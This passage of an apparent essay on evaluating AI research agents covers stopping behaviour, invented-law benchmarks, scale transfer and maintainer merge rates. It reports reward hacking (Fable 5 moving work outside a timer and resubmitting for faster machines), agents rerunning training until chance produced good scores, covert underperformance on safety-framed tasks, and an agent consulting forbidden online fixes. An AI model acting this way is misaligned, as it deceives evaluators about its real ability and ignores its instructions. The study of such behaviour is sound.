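In terms of the stopping formula, these agents registered each failure but didn't act on the total. Telling the smaller models how many actions they had left made them answer, but only at the deadline. When the experimenters doubled the budget, the answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The successful fix was a rule in the surrounding software that forced an answer after five useless results in a row. Most of the models were small, and the strongest, Claude Sonnet 5, did partly stop on the evidence by itself, so leading research agents may be better at this.

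Agents also make the opposite mistake of stopping too early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) reports that an agent tended to settle on the first idea that looked defensible, in one case an idea whose score was within random variation of the baseline. An outside program prevented it from stopping there. In another run, the same program made the agent try further ideas before it allowed the agent to conclude that the baseline should stay, which is a null result after a proper search. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results, and some collaborators thought they had done so prematurely.

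*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which covers coding agents, calls these errors over-persistence and premature handoff. A fair test has to penalise both. If every task were impossible, an agent that always gave up immediately would get a perfect score.

Some InnovationEval agents reran training until chance produced a good score, which shows that persisting too long can also make the evidence unreliable. An agent under pressure to report a gain has a reason to create the appearance of one if it finds none.

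Few research benchmarks directly test the decision to quit. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes a category of tasks on independent judgement, such as disagreeing with instructions or recognising a dead end. The best agents passed 76.9% of these tasks. But almost all the benchmark's tasks take less than ten minutes, so an agent never has to abandon a direction it has spent days on.

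### Why evaluators check that a task can be done

When every agent fails a task, the agents may be too weak, or the task may have a missing file, a faulty scoring script or an unreachable target. Evaluators want a reference solution because a working one rules out most of these faults. When the GPT-5 agent failed 14 of 15 runs on ResearchGym, the reproduced scores made it hard to blame the tasks. The score of zero out of 135 on *Into the Unknown* is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 15 problems have a solution that meets every condition.

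Broken tasks matter most when scores are very high or very low. Suppose one task in ten is broken. An agent that can do half of the sound tasks scores 45% instead of 50%, which hardly matters. But an agent stuck at 90% may have solved every solvable task, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it still had room to improve.

Builders of impossible tasks need checks too. Zhong and colleagues had a language model write the contradictory tests. For SWE-bench, they ran the changed tests against the original correct solution and against no change at all. They removed 8.8% of the single-error versions, which passed with one or the other and so weren't impossible. They didn't check the LiveCodeBench versions in this way, because that benchmark lacks standard solutions. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) begins with tasks that agents have completed, identifies the tools that every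 successful run used, and takes those tools away. Each impossible task therefore has a solvable twin. (An agent could conceivably find a route that none of the successful runs took.)

Only the evaluator needs to know whether a task is solvable. A benchmark could mix solvable and unsolvable tasks, not tell the agent which are which, and give credit for a well-supported report that there is nothing to find. None of these studies gave agents the same research task with and without a guarantee that it was solvable, so the guarantee's effect on scores remains unmeasured.

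The unsolvable half is hard to build because it is usually impossible to prove that no better training method exists. One solution is to generate text from a random process with known probabilities. No model's expected loss can fall below the entropy of that process, which measures its unavoidable unpredictability. If the baseline already reaches that limit, the evaluator can be certain that no method can lower the expected loss further. However, the task then uses artificial data instead of real language.

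## Experiments with invented domains, synthetic data and small-scale models

Evaluators use several stand-ins for real research material, including text from a random process with known probabilities. The main reason is that nobody can have published the answer to a problem about a law or dataset that the evaluator made up. But an agent's success or failure on made-up material may not carry over to real research.

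### Three kinds of stand-in

An evaluator can invent the rules of a task, for example by making gravity weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square, or by requiring a language model to work without division, as RE-Bench does. An evaluator can also write a program that generates the data, and then knows exactly what there is to find in it. Or they can shrink a real problem to a small model or dataset, so that an experiment takes minutes. In RE-Bench's scaling-law task, for example, the agent extrapolates from tiny training runs.

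These stand-ins differ in how well they prevent recall. An altered law has no published answer. Generated data can be new each time, but the best method for analysing it may be a standard textbook one. Shrinking a problem does very little to prevent recall, because people have often published the most on small standard problems.

MLGym, a suite of machine learning tasks for agents, includes games, mazes and logic problems. Benchmark designers can generate any number of new mazes, and no agent can have memorised the routes through them. But in a machine learning task the agent has to train or program something that finds the route, and it may have memorised one of the many published methods for doing that. New mazes therefore protect against contamination less than they seem to.

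Models can still practise when the problems are invented. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 propose 1,000 research topics and turn them into tasks in MLGym's format, most of them built around real public datasets. After automatic debugging, 555 tasks worked. They then trained small open models on about 17,000 of GPT-5's better attempts. The models' overall MLGym scores rose by 5.7% to 9.1%. A 14-billion-parameter model's score on another suite, MLAgentBench, rose from 0.13 to 0.42, though it varied a lot between runs. These results fit Kwa's argument that laboratories can train on whatever a program can grade. They don't show how much of the gain came from familiarity with the format, because the models may also have become better at debugging in general.

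### Altered laws of physics

The closest we have to controlled evidence on invented rules comes from work on scientific law discovery. There, the agent looks for an equation, which takes far fewer steps than developing a training method, and it never trains a model. The results are a reasonable guide to how language models cope with unfamiliar rules, but only weak evidence of how they would do machine learning research under such rules.

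Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, started from 12 well-known physical laws and altered them as follows:

1. They wrote each law as a tree of operations and changed one or two of its operators or numbers. A square might become a cube, for instance.
2. They adjusted the units of the law's physical constant so that the equation still made sense dimensionally.
3. They altered the resulting "easy" laws again to get "medium" ones, and altered those to get "hard" ones. This produced 108 laws.
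4. They put each law into three simulated settings, for 324 tasks in all. In the plainest setting, the agent measures the law's output directly. In the others, the law is part of a larger system, and the agent has to work backward using other equations that it is given.

If gravity weakens with the cube of distance, an agent that can measure the force directly can double the distance, see the force fall by a factor of eight instead of four, and infer the exponent. An agent that can only observe an orbit first has to work out the force from the motion. An answer counts as correct if the equation has the right form, whatever values the agent gives the constants. The table shows the percentage of laws that four of the models recovered.

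| Model | Law alone, easy | Law alone, hard | Complex system, easy | Complex system, hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.4 | 83.3 | 68.8 | 29.9 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 13.9 | 65.0 |
| o4-mini | 91.0 | 47.2 | 46.5 | 2.8 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

Adding more alterations to a lone law lowered GPT-5's score by only 9 points, whereas moving an easy law into a complex system lowered it by 24. The strongest model evidently had little trouble with an unfamiliar equation when it could measure the equation directly. But Zheng and colleagues note that the hard laws are both more complex and further from anything in the training data, so comparing them with the easy laws doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. The easy laws are altered too, so the main results include no familiar law to compare them with.

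The simulated experiments are also tidier than real ones. When Zheng and colleagues added noise at a level of 0.0001 to the measurements, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 13–15%. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which uses the same benchmark with newer models, leaves the noise out. The agent is also told which quantities matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) objects that interactive physics tests typically do this, so they barely test the conceptual part of discovery. Both simplifications make scores too high as a measure of scientific ability, which counteracts the effect of removing recall.

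### Familiar and unfamiliar equations compared

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared unfamiliar equations with familiar ones in *LLM-SRBench*. They took 100 physics equations from Richard Feynman's lectures and turned them into 111 problems by solving for a different variable. A problem that asks for kinetic energy, given mass and speed, might become one that asks for speed, given mass and energy. The physics is unchanged, but people write the new formula down less often. They also built 128 synthetic problems that add invented terms to known ones. In chemistry, for example, a reaction rate might combine an ordinary decay term with an invented one such as $kA^2/(1+\beta A^4)$, where *A* is a concentration.

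The best system found 31.5% of the transformed equations. On the synthetic problems, the highest score was 28.1%, in materials science, and no system exceeded 11.1% in chemistry. These scores are low partly because the systems ran on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which are far weaker than current models.

The comparison with the original equations remains more useful. Transformed equations were considerably harder than original ones with the same number of operations and variables, even among the shortest equations, so length doesn't explain the difference. Llama's error on the original equations dropped sharply within the first few attempts, which suggests that it had memorized them.

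However, the way Shojaee and colleagues chose the problems exaggerates the gap. They discarded every transformed problem that a language model could solve without looking at the data, but kept originals that models could solve in the same way, so the easiest problems remained only among the originals. The models' inability to recall the transformed problems probably explains much of the gap, but we can't tell from the experiment how much.

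In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured recall directly. They collected 118 problems, each with real data and at least one published formula, from 381 scientific papers. Each problem has two versions. In the real version, the agent tries to fit the data better than the best published formula. In the altered version, the agent experiments on a simulator whose hidden law is a published formula with new terms added, and tries to recover the whole law.

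Before the test, they gave each of 14 models only the names of a problem's variables and asked for the formula five times. A model counted as remembering the formula if at least three answers matched. All 14 models remembered 11 of the formulas, and none remembered 46. On the altered problems, the results were:

| Formula | Agent recovered the published part | Agent recovered the whole altered law |
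|---|---|---|
| Remembered by all models | 92% | 12–13% |
| Remembered by no model | 61% | 12–13% |

Recall clearly helped models recover the part of the law that was in the literature. It made no visible difference to how often they recovered the whole law, which was just as rare for famous formulas as for obscure ones. GPT-6 did much better than average, recovering 42% of all the altered laws and 39% of those whose published formula no model remembered, so its success can't be mostly recall.

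Recognising a famous equation may also lead a model to stop looking too early. Of the attempts that recovered the published part, about 14% also recovered the rest when the formula was famous, compared with about 20% when it was obscure. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models recovered the familiar equation and none found the added terms. But Huang and colleagues didn't assign problems to the groups at random, and the terms added to famous laws may have been harder to detect.

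Their two versions also allow a rare comparison between real and invented problems on the same subjects. Models that did well on one version tended to do well on the other (r = 0.83 across the 14 models, and about the same without the weakest). However, GPT-6's score on the real version of a problem was almost uncorrelated with its score on the altered version (r = 0.06 across problems). Part of this is due to the scoring, which rewards a good fit on the real version and the right structure on the altered one, and to each model attempting each version only once. Still, evaluators could probably use invented problems to rank models, but they shouldn't rely on them to learn which real problems a model can solve.

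### Separating recall, difficulty and strangeness

A model might score lower on an altered law because it can't remember the answer, because the new equation is harder for anyone to find, or because the familiar setting leads it to expect the original law. Comparing scores on the original and altered laws doesn't separate these causes. An evaluator could separate them by also disguising the setting, for example by calling the masses and the distance *x*, *y* and *z*. The scores below are invented.

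| Law | Usual names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 70% |
| Altered | 50% | 65% |

The total drop from the original law to the altered one, both with their usual names, is 45 points. It breaks down as

$$95 - 50 = (95-70) + (70-65) + (65-50) = 25 + 5 + 15$$

Disguising the original law removes the cue for recall and lowers the score by 25 points. Altering a law that is already disguised makes the equation harder and lowers the score by 5. Restoring the usual names to the altered law lowers it by another 15, because those names now prompt the model to recall ordinary gravity. The report name that misled o1 in METR's document search was a similar cue.

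The breakdown is imperfect because disguised names hide both the formula and general knowledge that a physicist would legitimately use, such as the fact that most forces weaken with distance. Testing people on the same four versions would help show how much of the 5 points is ordinary difficulty.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses 15 simulated rooms, one that obeys ordinary physics and 14 that each change a single law. One ordinary room allows only a limited comparison, but it could show whether an agent has trouble with the simulation itself. A machine learning equivalent would give agents the same optimiser task on real text and on a made-up grammar, and would call the standard methods by their usual names in some runs and by neutral names in others.

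### From small models to large ones

An agent working on a small model may find a real improvement that disappears in a larger one. In the best-studied case, an optimiser comparison by Wen and colleagues, the advantage of the best optimisers over AdamW shrank to 1.1 times for the largest models.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the advantage has to shrink. It studied three optimisers of the same kind, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo. As a network gets wider, the best learning rate changes differently for each optimiser, so Qiu and colleagues derived a separate rule for adjusting each one. They also reduced weight decay (a setting that pulls weights toward zero) in proportion to the width. With these rules, all three optimisers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million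 to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished when the rules were wrong.

Small errors in the settings matter this much because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. If loss *L* depends on compute *C* as $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, then for small changes

$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{dL}{L}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly mistuned large run can cancel an optimiser's whole advantage.

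The two results may be less contradictory than they look. Wen and colleagues measured their figure of 1.1 on models trained with eight times the usual amount of data for their size, whereas Qiu and colleagues studied training that makes the best use of a given compute budget. Wen and colleagues also found that the best optimiser changed with the amount of data. Either way, a laboratory can't benefit from an optimiser that works best on a small model until someone works out how to tune it for a large one, which an agent in a small benchmark task never has to do.

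Other small-scale findings are also unreliable:

- *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) tested whether small models rank mixtures of training data in the same order as large ones. With ordinary learning rates the rank correlation was below 0.75, but with very low ones it rose above 0.92.
- *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared eight ways of training a language model further after its initial training, at four sizes up to 7 billion parameters. The ranking changed with the size of the model.
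- In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent found that blending pairs of training images reduced accuracy by 0.68 percentage points for a small model on CIFAR-10. For a model about four times as large on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, the same technique raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent carried its old settings over and rechecked them only after a person prompted it.

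The first of these results is fairly encouraging, since it shows that researchers can sometimes make small experiments more reliable. But they have to run large experiments as well to find out whether they have succeeded. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues more generally that no number of small runs can establish that their results hold at a larger scale. It adds that pretraining loss is the favourable case for extrapolation because it changes smoothly with scale, while some abilities appear suddenly.

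### Do agents' own discoveries transfer?

Improvements that agents find on small models often work on somewhat larger ones too. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent run 700 experiments on a small language model over two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger but still fairly small model by 11%. The agent averaged one experiment every four minutes, a pace no laboratory could match with large models.

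*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) extended Karpathy's setup to nine goals, such as using fewer parameters or less memory while keeping prediction quality above a threshold. Each trial in the search trained a model for at most ten minutes. The researchers then gave the collected discoveries to a new search for better prediction quality, and trained the resulting model for an hour. Its loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program with the same compute. Discoveries from ten-minute runs were therefore still useful in an hour-long run, although the final model was no larger than the original.

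The choice of goal also mattered. A conventional search method, designed to lower loss by adjusting only a fixed list of settings, came last across the nine goals. A simple agent that tried one change at a time came second, ahead of several more elaborate systems. The ranking might have been quite different on a benchmark with a single number to improve.

Transfer to a commercial model is a much harder test. Claude agents beat human researchers on an alignment task that used open models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, according to The Decoder. When Anthropic applied the agents' best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic measured the result in only one simple way, so the method might have done better under another. But the company also observed that the agents tended to exploit quirks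 of the models and datasets they worked with, which a small, fixed task rewards.

Later, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it had tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the model's safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agent worked directly on the large model that Anthropic wanted to improve, so the gain didn't have to transfer from a smaller model. The earlier failure may therefore reflect the difficulty of transfer more than the agents' ability to do research.

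### Training an image classifier in under two seconds

In a 2026 evaluation, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked on a very small machine learning problem, training a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on a single chip. The public record was 1.98 seconds. Each model had five attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access.

Fable 5 reached 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. Its main idea was to train on shrunken images first (24 pixels wide, then 28, then the full 32), so that the early steps take less compute. People often do this on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but nobody had done it in the public CIFAR-10 contest. Four of Fable's five attempts included a version of the idea. This was modest but useful research, and it shows that techniques that work on larger problems can also help on small ones.

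Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record, so the evaluators let them start from an older solution that took 2.59 seconds. Both then appeared to gain about 23%, but most of this came from shortening the training schedule, which the evaluators had lengthened so that the solution would reliably reach 94%. Both models also thought of shrinking the images but never tried it. In one run, Opus wrongly believed that an existing solution already did something similar.

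Recall was a problem even though the task was tiny. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had memorised the entire older solution, and Fable 5 had memorised the record. If the agents had started from an ordinary network, they could have produced most of their apparent progress from memory. Starting them from the best known solution, which any public contest allows, removes that advantage because there is nothing better to remember.

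Fable 5 also gamed the test extensively. The evaluators' timer showed a 22.0% improvement, but only 7.6% remained after they removed the illegitimate changes and ran the solution 200 times. The agent had moved data preparation outside the timed part of the program and resubmitted identical solutions in the hope of landing on a faster machine. It also made the program pause for 60 untimed seconds so that the chip could cool, which saved about 9 milliseconds. In its notes, it called only other changes "genuine", so it apparently knew that some of these tricks didn't speed up training. It often turned to them after finishing its legitimate work, when the software running the test prompted it to keep improving.

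Some of these tricks help only because the task is so small. Saving nine milliseconds shortens a two-second run by about half a percent, but it is negligible in a run that lasts a month. A small task can therefore lead an agent to work on details that a laboratory would ignore, and a program that measures only time doesn't distinguish those details from more useful improvements. METR considers public contests useful evidence when the task corresponds to real AI research and development, such as training a language model. CIFAR-10 meets that condition less well than the language model contests do.

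### Agents that recognise a test

An invented domain can also reveal that the task is a test. Few real users would ask for the law of gravity in a universe where it follows an inverse cube, or want a language model that computes without division, so a capable model could easily infer that it is being tested. It might then try harder than it would for a real user, put in less effort because nothing depends on the result, or treat the score as the only thing that matters. Fable 5's behaviour on CIFAR-10 fits the last of these, but it was told that only its best recorded score would count, so it had the same incentive whether or not it suspected a test.

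The way an evaluator presents a task can affect results. OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

To measure how recognising a test affects an agent, an evaluator would have to keep the problem the same and change only the signs that it is a test. Half of the runs might present an optimiser task as a benchmark with a score, and the other half as a request from a colleague who needs a faster training script. The evaluator could then compare how many experiments the agent ran, when it stopped and its final result. This is easy to arrange for a shrunken version of a real problem but much harder for an invented one, because the strange rules that prevent recall also suggest a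 test.

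## Studies that rescore or rate benchmark work for realism

Changing a task's domain or wording usually changes its difficulty too, so it's hard to know how much of a difference in scores comes from realism. Some researchers avoid this problem by leaving the tasks unchanged. They either rate existing tasks for realism and check whether agents do worse on the more realistic ones, or take work that a program has already scored and ask people whether they could use it.

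### METR's messiness ratings

Kwa and colleagues rated HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness, a count of features that they expected to be typical of real work and difficult for AI agents. Two contractors and a researcher marked 16 features as present or absent. They fall into roughly five groups:

- Scoring: a program doesn't decide everything, the instructions don't fully explain the score, the solution has to meet unstated requirements, or the agent has no ready-made way to check its work.
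- Environment: it changes by itself, the agent can't easily reset it, early mistakes do permanent damage, a resource can run out, or it is hard to tell which effects the agent caused.
- Other parties: an opponent exploits weaknesses, or the agent has to coordinate with others in real time.
- The agent itself: it has to modify itself or build its own tools, or permanently improve its general performance.
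- Origin and novelty: the task comes from real work that nobody has simplified, it requires information the agent couldn't have known in advance, or an unusual constraint makes it harder.

Unstated requirements are the easiest for a benchmark to miss. For example, a small language model might reach the required loss but take a minute to produce each token, which would make it useless.

The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

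The optimiser example from the first section shows where the difference comes from. Its contamination-proof version would score about 3, because random variation hides the agent's effects, the agent has to experiment on an unfamiliar system, and the odd architecture is an unusual constraint. The real project wouldn't have the odd architecture, but it would have a real origin, unstated requirements, human judges and several other features from the list. So the messiness score doesn't quite measure realism, since an artificial rule can add a point.

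For each HCAST task, Kwa and colleagues compared the agents' success rate with the rate that the task's length predicts, and fitted a line to the differences:

$$S_{\text{observed}} - S_{\text{predicted}} = a - 0.081\,m$$

Here *m* is the messiness score and *a* is a constant. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower at equal task length. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not (R² = 0.25). The transcripts are consistent with this, since two of the hardest tasks for their length required agents to work out a hidden function when every probe was costly.

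Messiness didn't visibly slow progress, though. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 points in both the messier and the tidier group. All the models tested are now well behind the frontier.

### Extrapolating to a research paper

It is tempting to extend the line to real research. Going from the average task to the low end of the range for a research paper gives

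$$(9 - 3.2) \times 8.1 \approx 47 \text{ points}$$

An agent that completes half of average tasks of a given length would then complete 3% of research projects of that length. At the high end of the range, the loss is 96 points, which would make the success rate minus 46%.

The second result is impossible, and the first isn't much more reliable. The data stop at a score of 8, so they include no task as messy as even the simplest research paper. The straight line is also an assumption, which Kwa and colleagues use only to give a rough idea of the size of the effect. A logistic curve with the same slope at 50% would put the agent's success rate at 13%, not 3%. The unit is also slightly unclear, because Kwa and colleagues describe the plotted quantity as a difference, but elsewhere in the appendix they define it as a fraction of the predicted rate. Under that definition, the agent's success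 rate would fall to about 27%.

They also chose the features partly because models of the time seemed to struggle with them. They acknowledge that this probably exaggerates the effect of messiness, and they expect adjustments for it to work less well for models released much later. The count gives all 16 features the same weight, although current models may handle some easily and still struggle with others.

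Comparing tasks at equal length is also difficult, because messier tasks tend to be longer and very few short tasks are messy. If the length curve has the wrong shape, as Fithian's refitted data suggest, part of the resulting error can look like an effect of messiness.

The ratings make it likely that research was harder for these models than benchmark tasks of the same length, but we can't infer from them how much harder.

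### Code that passes its tests

The other approach keeps the agent's work and changes who scores it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received each issue and the code from before the fix. METR then ran the human developer's tests, which the agent hadn't seen.

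The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR staff also reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and found none that the project could merge into its main code without substantial extra work.

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
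| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Attempts that passed the tests had nearly as many problems outside the core functionality as attempts that failed. One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version worked, but it didn't use an existing helper function, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. In another case, the agent's function returned a list that the human version didn't. The instructions didn't specify whether to return the list, and the tests didn't check for it.

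METR estimated that fixing the four attempts that passed would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers typically spent on an issue. These are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects, but they suggest that unmergeable code can still save time.

The headline result of 0 out of 15 is weaker than it sounds, because 11 of those attempts failed the tests. Only the four that passed can show whether the tests are too lenient. Even if maintainers would merge half of all passing solutions, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about 6% of the time.

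Internet access also caused some contamination. In several runs the agent found the original developer's fix on GitHub, although its instructions prohibited looking at later code. METR excluded those runs. Real issues from public projects are natural tasks, but their solutions are usually easy to find online.

The 18 issues came from METR's own trial, in which early-2025 AI tools had slowed down experienced developers, and METR wanted to know why. METR (2026) has since reported that newer models seem to speed developers up.

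### What maintainers would merge

In March, METR (2026) published a larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software issues, with actual maintainers as judges. The five models, dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, were Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

1. METR collected the models' solutions to 95 issues from three projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. It counted every solution that failed the benchmark's tests as a rejection.
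2. Four active maintainers reviewed the solutions that passed, without being told who had written them.
3. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years earlier.
4. METR divided each model's merge rate by the rate for the human solutions.

The last step matters because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, even though their projects had previously accepted all of them. A model with a raw merge rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50% (34/68). Without the human comparison, a reader might have blamed the models for every rejection.

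The adjusted merge rate was still 24 points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR had only one maintainer each for Sphinx and pytest, so personal standards may explain some of this.

Maintainers rejected code for poor quality, for breaking other parts of the project, and sometimes for not fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 had barely more solutions merged than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due only to poor code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models by the maintainers' standard.

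Prejudice against AI code is unlikely to explain the gap, because the maintainers weren't told whether a human or an AI wrote the code, though they may sometimes have guessed from its style. Hiding the source was a sensible precaution. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents said they were likely to accept tests added by a human without further explanation if the code passed automatic checks, compared with 61.5% for tests added by an AI. The order and wording of the questions probably exaggerated the difference.

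Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed solutions across 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work.

The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a problem in 14 of the 15 attempts it reviewed in 2025.

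The gap looks much larger when converted into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did, which METR describes as a roughly sevenfold overstatement. The estimates are shaky because SWE-bench issues cover a narrow range of lengths. A constant sevenfold error would delay a forecast by about 1.7 years at the 218-day doubling time used earlier.

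The error would matter more if it grew over time. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only models that had led the field at release. *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues from the same data that programming ability didn't improve for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, especially since they include both flagships and cheaper models.

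### Newer models

According to the same essay, nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest thing to a repeat on 2026 models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down their standards for merging. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours.

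A solution that fails any of the blocker criteria scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. Programs check the criteria that can be tested automatically, including whether the agent's own tests fail on the original code, as useful tests should. A language model judges style and design.

In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, so the code would have passed ordinary tests. But a later change to the function would have affected only the first line of these warnings, so the maintainer had decided that code with this flaw could not be merged.

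Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks in June and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses larger tasks and stricter criteria:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Current models still fall well short of what maintainers ask for, at least on tasks that Cognition chose for their difficulty. But these scores don't measure the gap that METR measured, because Cognition doesn't report how often the same solutions pass ordinary tests or how well people score. If maintainers reject a third of merged human work, a perfect score may not be a realistic standard. Laboratories can also train models on such lists of criteria, as they can on anything else that software can grade.

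METR's November update includes evidence closer to research. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks that a program can check, capabilities kept improving exponentially. The older software studies show the same pattern, but designing an evaluation is a different task from writing code, so the scoring method can't explain all of the difference in results.

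### From code to research results

Automated grading has the same basic problem in research as in software. A program checks only a few of the things that matter to the person who will use the work, but a submission has to get nearly all of them right to be useful. Human ratings of research are probably also noisy, as they are for software, so anyone who asks experts to rate AI research should mix in human research and not tell them which is which.

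The size of the gap in software studies doesn't carry over to research. Many of the complaints from METR's reviewers concerned documentation, formatting and test coverage, which matter a lot in a library that hundreds of people maintain. A researcher who runs a script twice and throws it away can ignore most of these complaints, so on these points software studies probably exaggerate the problem for research.

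In research, the more serious danger is that a result can meet its metric and still be misleading. In the optimiser example, AdamW needs 3,000 steps and the agent's method needs 2,700, so the program gives a score of 0.5. If a better-tuned AdamW needs only 2,750, the real advantage is 50 steps instead of 300, but the score is the same. A reviewer who reads only the code may find it correct, tidy and well documented, and so have no reason to object.

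Code changes meant to make a program faster are a close equivalent in software. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reran 30 such changes that agents had written and projects had merged. Eighteen delivered the intended gain, while nine produced no significant gain or slowed the program down. The agents' tests were little help because in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the old code. Human reviewers had accepted the changes, so holistic scoring would have been wrong as well.

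Other faults appear only after a change is in use. Barnett (2026, *Who Finishes the Job?*) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agent changes would. Agents wrote most of these fixes, so the extra work doesn't fall mainly on people.

A misleading research result is likely to be harder to correct than a bug. Other researchers may build on it before anyone notices, and nobody can confirm the result just by reading the code. Someone has to tune the baseline properly and rerun the comparison, which can take as much work as the original experiment.

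## Tests built from research work in progress

Whether a piece of research is usable depends partly on the project it belongs to, including what the researchers have already decided, which files are out of date, and which comparison they care about. Invented tasks have no such project behind them, but unfinished research does, and its solution is unlikely to be in a model's training data because nobody has published it. Evaluators who can get access to such work can use it for uncontaminated tasks instead of inventing them.

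### Cutting a task out of a project

For *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) recruited researchers and collected their conversations with AI agents, along with all the project files. They used these to make 75 tasks, each a single step in the middle of a project, such as fixing code that crashed or adding another table to a draft. Not all the projects are in machine learning, and one is a review article about a form of cell death.

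They build a task as follows:

1. They select a session whose goals are clear from the record, whose work is of medium or high difficulty, and whose outcome someone can check.
2. They pick one of the researcher's requests, usually near the middle of the session, and cut there. The agent under test sees nothing from after the cut.
3. They rebuild the workspace as it stood at that moment by replaying the log of file changes. They don't tidy it, so superseded drafts, misleading file names and the remains of failed runs all stay. If the replay disagrees with the transcript, they discard the cut.
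4. They write the instructions in three parts. "Background" summarises the earlier requests that still apply, "Requirements" keeps the current request and says what to deliver, and "Environment" lists the tools and limits.
5. They turn what the researcher wanted into a hidden checklist of yes-or-no items.

A workspace holds 41 files on average, and in about two thirds of the tasks an agent wrote some of them earlier in the session. The background summarizes an average of 36 messages, with about ten requests that still apply.

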